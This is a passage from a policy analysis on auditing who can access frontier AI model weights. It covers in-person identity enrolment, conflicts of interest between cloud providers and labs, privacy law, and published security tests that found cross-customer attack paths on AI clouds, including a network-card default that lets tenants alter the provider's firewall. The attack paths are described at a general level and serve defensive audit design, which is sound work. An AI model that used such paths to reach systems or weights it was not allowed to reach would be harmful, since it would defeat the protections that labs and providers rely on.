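The claim that the lab's own reports can be left out is also weaker inside the layers that the lab runs, such as the folders of a shared file system. On bare-metal machines, the provider would have little to list.

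### Who is behind each credential

To connect names to people without relying on the lab, someone else has to check who they are. An independent issuer could do this. It might be the provider or, if the provider shouldn't hold the names, an outside organisation. The enrolment volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sets out most of what the issuer would need. NIST wrote the guidelines mainly for government online services, so applying them to a training cluster is an inference. Enrolment might work like this:

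1. The engineer goes to an office with her identity documents. An enrolment officer checks that they are genuine and compares her face with the photograph. For the middle of its three identity levels, NIST accepts one document of the strongest kind or two of the next strongest.
2. The officer registers a hardware key to her. The key contains a secret that is designed never to leave the device, so a thief can't copy it as he could a password.
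3. When she wants to do something privileged, she presents the lab's token as usual and also proves directly to the provider that she has the key.
4. If she loses the key, she returns to the office for another.

The extra proof in the third step corresponds to the highest of NIST's three levels for accepting outside sign-ins, which NIST says protects against a compromised identity provider. A thief who could forge the lab's tokens would still need the engineer's key, and so would a lab that wanted to pass Bob off as Alice.

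NIST allows the token to identify the key that the user must present. That would be a poor choice here because the lab controls the token and could name Bob's key in it. The provider should instead check the key against the enrolment record.

Replacement keys are a weak point. Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack*, argues that NIST's rules allow a user to add a strong new key after signing in with a weaker method. An attacker with only a stolen password could then add their own key to the account. Making everyone return to the office for a replacement would prevent this, but it would keep an engineer locked out while a run is failing. Registering a spare key on the first visit would usually avoid the problem.

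The officers could also be bribed or deceived. NIST requires controls against collusion by enrolment staff, training for them in the signs of coercion, and a way for them to report a suspicious case without the applicant noticing. These measures wouldn't expose Maya's director, because Maya would enrol honestly and he wouldn't enrol.

The work seems manageable. If each enrolment took 20 minutes, one officer could enrol 400 researchers in about 133 hours, or 17 working days. The provider could reduce this by requiring the key only for dangerous actions. NIST allows such a division, and gives the example of a dam whose staff need stronger proof to change the flow of water than to view the dam's status.

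The provider doesn't need to learn everyone's name either. At its two higher levels for outside sign-ins, NIST forbids email addresses, usernames and employee numbers in the identifiers that systems exchange. The independent issuer could give each person a code, keep the list of names, and show the auditor the entries she needs. A provider that uses email addresses as usernames would have to stop doing so.

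Enrolment shows that a particular person received a particular key. The compute provider needs other evidence to find out whether that person still works at the lab and whether anyone else uses the key.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss | What still depends on the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key, enrolled in person | A real person received this key | Someone else using the key later | Whom it sends to enrol |
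| Staff interview | Shared accounts, and people acting for others | Anything staff don't know or won't disclose | Access to staff, and freedom from pressure |
| Payroll check | Whether the lab still pays this person | Contractors, and whether the job requires access | The records, unless a bank or payroll company supplies them |

A payroll check is best at finding people who have left. If a key still works in July but the lab last paid its owner in April, the auditor should ask why. She can also look for invented employees, though a lab determined to deceive her could put a real person on the payroll and let someone else use that person's key.

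Of the three, only interviews are likely to uncover Maya's director or the full group behind "night-ops". Suppose the auditor interviews five of the ten engineers, and each has a one-in-five chance of mentioning that they share the account. If their answers are independent, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Their answers won't be independent if a manager has told all ten to keep quiet.

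The auditor needs an independent issuer only if the lab itself might be dishonest. If theft is the only concern, the lab's own identity provider can link credentials to people, and the lab and the compute provider can compare their records to look for forged tokens. If the lab might be dishonest, interviews and payroll records can uncover some false names, but the auditor needs the independent issuer to connect each privileged action to someone whose identity an outsider has checked.

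Services have no identity documents, so the auditor has to check them differently. Attestation can identify the program that uses a service identity, and an enrolled person can take responsibility for it. The auditor also has to find out who can change the program, and the answer often depends on the lab's code repository.

### Why they have access

The lab's records might say that Maya can read team 3's checkpoints until the end of March because she is investigating a failed run. An auditor can check several parts of this explanation. The provider's machine records may show whether a run failed. A dated hash of the request can show that the lab wrote down the reason before granting the permission, and the enrolment records can show that someone other than Maya approved it.

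She can also compare the reason with what Maya did. If Maya downloaded the finished weights of a different model, the explanation was false or incomplete. CISA recommends the same kind of comparison for detecting stolen accounts. Its example is a human resources account that opens a database of cyber threats.

These tests can show that a reason is false, but a reason that passes them is still unproven. Maya might really be investigating a failed run and also want a copy of the checkpoints for a rival company. Linwei Ding's work at Google seems to have given him an ordinary reason to read the files he later took. Records of permissions, traffic or identity would not have shown what he intended to do with them.

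The explanation also has to come from the lab, because nobody else knows what work it has assigned. An auditor can interview Maya and her manager to check whether their accounts match, but both of them work for the lab. The auditor therefore can't verify this claim without relying on the lab's word, even with an independent issuer and complete logs.

If the lab doesn't explain a permission, the auditor could still report it as unnecessary, and the lab could then explain it or remove it. This would follow Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that auditors draw adverse inferences, as auditors in other fields do, when a company refuses access to information without adequate justification.

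A lab that invents a plausible reason would do better under this rule than one that refuses to answer. The auditor can limit the harm by pressing for narrow permissions that expire soon. If Maya's reason was false, permission to read one folder until the end of March exposes much less than permanent permission to read every folder.

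## Whether the provider is a fit auditor

An auditor who relies on a provider's records instead of the lab's has to trust the provider. But the provider may not want to report a problem at a lab it partly owns, and its own systems may be too insecure for its records to be reliable. The provider also needs a legal right to use the records.

### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Anthropic calls its cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" in the public filing for its share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In an earlier confidential version, Anthropic acknowledged that relying on a few partners could cause conflicts of interest (Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026)).

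OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft (2025) reported a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, it also receives part of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Amazon has invested in both labs. In February, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, with $35 billion of that subject to conditions.

Investments and computing deals often come together. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google in April 2026 each included about 5 gigawatts of computing capacity (Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*, 2026). Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board, and its shares in the company carry no votes (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*).

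SpaceX has been a direct rival of Anthropic since February 2026, when it bought xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models. In May it agreed to supply Anthropic with all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with more than 220,000 chips, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

| Provider | Lab | Provider's financial interest | Computing deal |
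|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Roughly 27% in October 2025, plus a share of revenue | Primary cloud partner |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion investment, partly conditional | $38 billion contract, expanded by $100 billion over eight years |
| Amazon | Anthropic | About 9%, capped at 12% | At least $110 billion through 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | Major investor, with an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares in the sale | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 |
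| Microsoft | Anthropic | Investor | At least $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | None announced with the deal | All of Colossus 1 |
| Google | Google | Same company | Its own data centres |
| SpaceX | xAI | Owner | Its own data centres |

Financial auditors could not work under these conditions. Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission bars an accounting firm from investing directly in a company it audits, having most other business relationships with it, or charging fees that depend on the audit's result. An accountant also can't audit books she kept, because she would be checking her own work.

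The auditor independence rule doesn't apply to access audits, but it shows how far the providers are from the usual standard. Under it, Microsoft could not audit OpenAI. Amazon could not audit Anthropic either, even without votes or a board seat, because it would lose money if Anthropic's value fell. A provider with no shares in the lab would still be selling it computing power. It would also be reviewing its own work, since its systems enforce many of the access rules and its staff hold some of the most powerful accounts.

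Long contracts remove one common pressure on auditors, the fear that an unhappy client will leave. Anthropic can cancel its Amazon commitment only if Amazon materially breaches the contract, and it must pay the difference if it spends less than it promised. But Amazon would have other reasons to keep quiet about a problem, including the fees it earns when its customers buy access to Anthropic's models. Reuters calculated that cloud platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar of such sales in 2025.

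A rival has the opposite bias. SpaceX might exaggerate a finding about Anthropic or use the audit to learn how Anthropic organises its work. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has written that the company reserves the right to take the capacity back if a customer's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026) points out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. A lab in that position would have good reason to show its provider as little as possible.

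### Why a provider might check anyway

A provider can also lose money if it doesn't check who has access. If a thief copied Anthropic's weights, Amazon's investment in the company could fall in value. An attacker with a stolen lab account might be able to reach the provider's own systems or other customers. A provider would also want to avoid the publicity if someone stole a well-known model from its data centre.

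These reasons are strongest when the lab is the victim, as in the insider cases at Google and ByteDance. They are weaker when a finding would embarrass the lab's leaders or delay a model that both the lab and the provider expect to sell. The provider is therefore least likely to audit honestly when the audit concerns the people who run the lab.

Liability could either encourage a provider to audit or discourage it. The standard division of responsibilities leaves the lab to manage its own users, so a provider probably carries little liability when one of them misuses an account. If it promised to check permissions and missed something, the lab or its investors might blame it for the loss, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to check.

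Heim and colleagues suggest requiring providers to be independent of their customers in order to hold an operating licence or receive advanced chips. They also suggest using competition law to limit partnerships in which the incentive to collude is strongest. Either measure would take years and would affect much more than access audits.

A simpler remedy is for the provider to supply the evidence and an outside auditor to judge it. Financial auditors routinely ask a company's bank to confirm the company's balances, even if the bank has also lent it money. The bank's conflict of interest matters less because the bank reports specific facts and doesn't give an opinion on the accounts. A provider could similarly sign its extract of the access rules and give it to the auditor.

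The provider could still leave something out of the extract, but a planted account or an earlier hash of the log might expose the gap. A provider that falsified the extract could then be caught in a specific lie, which is a stronger deterrent than the risk that someone disputes its opinion.

### Tests of the providers' own security

An honest provider's records are of limited use if outsiders can change the systems that produce them. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes what SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research company, found when it tested 32 clusters from 25 AI cloud providers between April and July 2026. "Neoclouds" are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips.

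The testers worked on provider-supplied clusters with a customer's access. They checked whether the installed software included fixes for publicly known flaws, then looked for mistakes in how the provider had separated its customers. When they tried to attack one customer account from another, they owned both accounts.

At one provider, several customers shared a Kubernetes control plane, which the software's maker recommended against. Much of the software was at least two years out of date. The program that manages each machine was reachable from the internet, and the provider hadn't properly blocked traffic between customers. Testers identified three possible ways to run commands in another customer's account and built a working attack for one of them in an afternoon.

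An access audit of that cluster could have produced an accurate list of the lab's own users and still missed everyone who could enter from a neighbouring account. To avoid this, the auditor would have to include other customers as possible principals or verify that customers are isolated from one another. A provider auditing a single lab would probably not think to include other customers, and if it verified the isolation, it would be checking its own work.

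Another provider's monitoring dashboard showed each customer only its own data. But the dashboard used a key that could read every customer's measurements and logs, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. These included project names in the job scheduler and how much storage each directory used. The dashboard's settings hid this permission, much as a storage folder's access list can hide who holds a role.

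The tests also found weak separation on the fast networks that connect AI chips. On one cluster, a leftover default setting let the testers list 532 machine names and connection points, some belonging to other customers. On a second cluster, a single key held by the provider gave administrator rights on every machine. An auditor should list that key as a privileged credential and ask how many of the provider's staff can use it.

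The most troubling flaw for an audit is in the network cards. Many AI servers contain NVIDIA's BlueField card, whose small built-in computer runs the provider's firewall and keeps customers separate. In its default mode, the card gives the server's administrator access to this computer. On a bare-metal server the administrator is usually the customer, so a lab's engineer could reach the computer that is supposed to restrict her. Her changes there would remain after the provider wiped the server for its next customer.

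The testers found this path open on at least one machine, after checking only a handful of providers. If lab staff can alter the firewall, the provider may not control the point every request has to cross, and the rules it reads may not be the ones in force. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that closes the path, and an auditor could ask for evidence that the provider has turned it on.

Nanos and colleagues don't say how many providers failed each test, so the results can't show how common these problems are, despite the article's title. They also don't name the providers whose customers could reach one another. Some checks established only that software was old, not that an attacker could exploit it on that cluster. SemiAnalysis rates cloud providers and sells research on them, so it benefits from attention to their faults.

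On the other hand, the testers looked only for flaws that were already public, and a capable attacker would try others. Providers also knew which clusters they were handing over, and at least one had rushed the setup to meet the request. The providers fixed or promised to fix everything within the 90 days SemiAnalysis allowed. But some responded slowly or with hostility, and SemiAnalysis then told those providers' customers and investors.

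One provider's response to a test hints at how providers might treat unwelcome audit results. In April 2026, its marketing staff twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about what the testers had been able to see, because it could harm the brand. The provider's engineers had already fixed the flaw. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence and corrected only the date of the test.

Nanos and colleagues also observe that frontier labs use bare-metal clusters from these companies and generally give the provider only read access. Fully managed clusters, where a provider's audit would work best, may therefore be uncommon among the labs that matter most. The labs' caution is reasonable given the test results.

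### Flaws that customers never hear about

Large cloud companies have more experienced security teams, but outsiders can't easily check their record. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a 2026 brief from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, finds that providers don't fully disclose flaws they can fix without any action by customers. Software companies normally give a serious flaw a public identification number, called a CVE, so others can track it. A flaw in a cloud service may never get one, because the provider can fix it without telling anyone.

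In 2024, Microsoft and Google announced that they would issue CVE numbers, which publicly identify security flaws, for critical flaws in their clouds. Each provider still decides which of its flaws are critical. A flaw without a number can't appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. The US government board that investigated the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service had recommended fuller disclosure, but the government dissolved it in early 2025.

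As that intrusion showed, written rules can be misleading if the software that applies them has a flaw. Suppose a flaw lets any user on a cluster act as an administrator from 1 to 20 March, and the provider quietly fixes it on the 21st. An audit that reconstructs March from the rules and the change log would report that 22 people had access to a folder, even though anyone on the cluster could have opened it for most of the month.

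The auditor could require the provider to tell her, in confidence, about every flaw its access controls had during the audit period. No published audit standard seems to require this. She would still depend on the provider to recognise and admit the flaws.

### Keeping the map secret

An audit's list of the ways to reach the model weights would help a thief, and it might also show a rival which projects exist and how many people work on each.

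An auditor can limit the damage by keeping less information. Once the lab has fixed a path, she usually needs only the finding, the date and evidence that the fix worked. She could delete the full map and keep only a hash of it, to check the lab's copy in a later dispute.

If she replaces names with codes, the codes should be random rather than hashed email addresses, which anyone with a staff directory could match to people. She should also store the table that links codes to names separately.

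Even random codes don't hide everyone's identity. If only one person at the lab can approve new administrators, her place on the map identifies her. Codes also don't hide the weak points. A thief who learns that a certain service identity leads to every checkpoint can look for its credential without knowing any names.

Running the comparison inside a trusted execution environment would be safer, because nobody would need to see the whole map. But it takes more work than sending two spreadsheets to an auditor, and it still produces a list of open weaknesses that someone has to guard until the lab fixes them.

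A neutral third party could run the comparison and hold the resulting map. This would keep the map away from an investor or rival, but the third party would become a target itself. A company that audited several labs might end up with one credential that could read all their maps, a risk similar to that of the shared monitoring key that SemiAnalysis found.

Someone also has to check the auditor's access. The lab and the provider can do this together, which avoids hiring a second auditor whose access would also need checking. The auditor's accounts would go on the list she is auditing, with read-only rights and an end date, and the provider would send the lab a log of everything she opened. The lab could object if she examined a folder outside the agreed scope, and she could object if the lab cut off her access early. This arrangement is an inference, and it would fail if the two companies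 colluded against her.

### Contracts and employee privacy

A provider may have a record in its systems but no right to use it for an audit. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the terms of the three largest clouds. Amazon doesn't access or use customers' content without their consent and discloses it only when the law requires. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default. Google's looser terms let it process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services.

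These terms mainly protect what customers store and create. Their treatment of access rules is less clear, because the customer writes the rules but the provider has to read them to run the service. A provider could argue that reviewing them helps keep its service secure. That argument is weaker if the provider sends the results to an outside auditor or regulator, and a lab could then claim a breach of contract. A material breach by Amazon could release Anthropic from a commitment of at least $110 billion.

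The lab can settle the matter by consenting in a written contract that names the records, the purpose, the people who may see them and the date by which they must delete them. The contract should also stop the lab from withdrawing consent after a bad result.

The lab's consent may not cover its employees. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a record of what an identifiable engineer can do is personal data, even if a code replaces her name, as long as the company can still match the two. The lab needs a lawful reason to share the record and should share no more than the audit requires. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, also has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor them.

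The audit should start with a list of standing permissions, which intrudes less than a log of everything an engineer did. Payroll checks and interviews are more sensitive. The auditor could ask a payroll company to confirm only that the lab still pays a person, without revealing her salary.

### If a government ordered the audit

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment would matter if the government required the audit, because it prohibits unreasonable searches by the government and by private companies acting as its agents. It probably doesn't apply when a provider checks a lab's permissions for its own security or at the lab's request.

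Courts have considered a similar question about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to search. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court relied on this distinction when it held that Google had not acted as a government agent. For the same reason, Lu expects courts to uphold a rule requiring providers to report only what they already know.

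An access audit would be harder to defend on that basis, because its purpose is to look for something. If a law required providers to search their customers' permissions, a court could decide that the providers were working for the government. Providers might reply that they had an independent business purpose, as Facebook successfully argued in another case. But Lu doubts this would persuade a court if the monitoring began only after the law required it.

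A court would then have to decide whether the lab could reasonably expect the records to stay private. People generally lose that expectation for information they give a company for its ordinary business, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu concludes that a lab probably has no reasonable expectation of privacy in usage logs but may well have one in encrypted content. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, however, has argued that encryption can't create an expectation of privacy by itself.

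Permission records would probably fall on both sides of that line. Kubernetes rules that the provider applies every day look like ordinary business records, while the file permissions inside an encrypted volume look more like private content. This is an inference from Lu's categories, since no court has ruled on the question.

If a provider's program flags a path to the weights and no employee has read the underlying configuration, a regulator may need a warrant to open it. Appeals courts disagree about whether a government official needs one to open a file that a program has flagged but no employee has read. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, the provider would be safer having an employee review each result before a regulator does.

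Providers have their own First Amendment rights, which limit the government's power to make them speak. Courts are more tolerant when the required statement is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. "Role C can write to this folder" would probably qualify, but "Role C has more access than it needs" is a judgement, so a court might look more strictly at a law that required it. Lu also argues that the government probably can't force a provider to write software that breaks its customers' encryption.

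Most of these difficulties disappear if a law puts the duty on the lab. The lab could hire an auditor and consent to the provider releasing records. A court would have less reason to treat the provider as a government agent, though the lab might argue that its consent wasn't voluntary.

### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring an access audit. It gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures for unreleased weights include authorising only the people and software that need access, and auditing that access at least every six months. The developer is responsible for these measures and may use others that achieve the same goals.

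California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by insiders. A developer could comply without letting its compute provider check anyone's permissions. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into effect on 1 January 2027.

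In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so it can't require a provider to examine a customer's accounts.

The customer-identification rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have applied directly to cloud companies. They would have had to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, but not which of the customer's employees could use the cluster.

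President Trump has since revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025. Before deciding that it has no legal obligation to look, a provider would need to check whether the department has finalised or withdrawn the rule and whether Illinois's SB 315 adds any audit duties.
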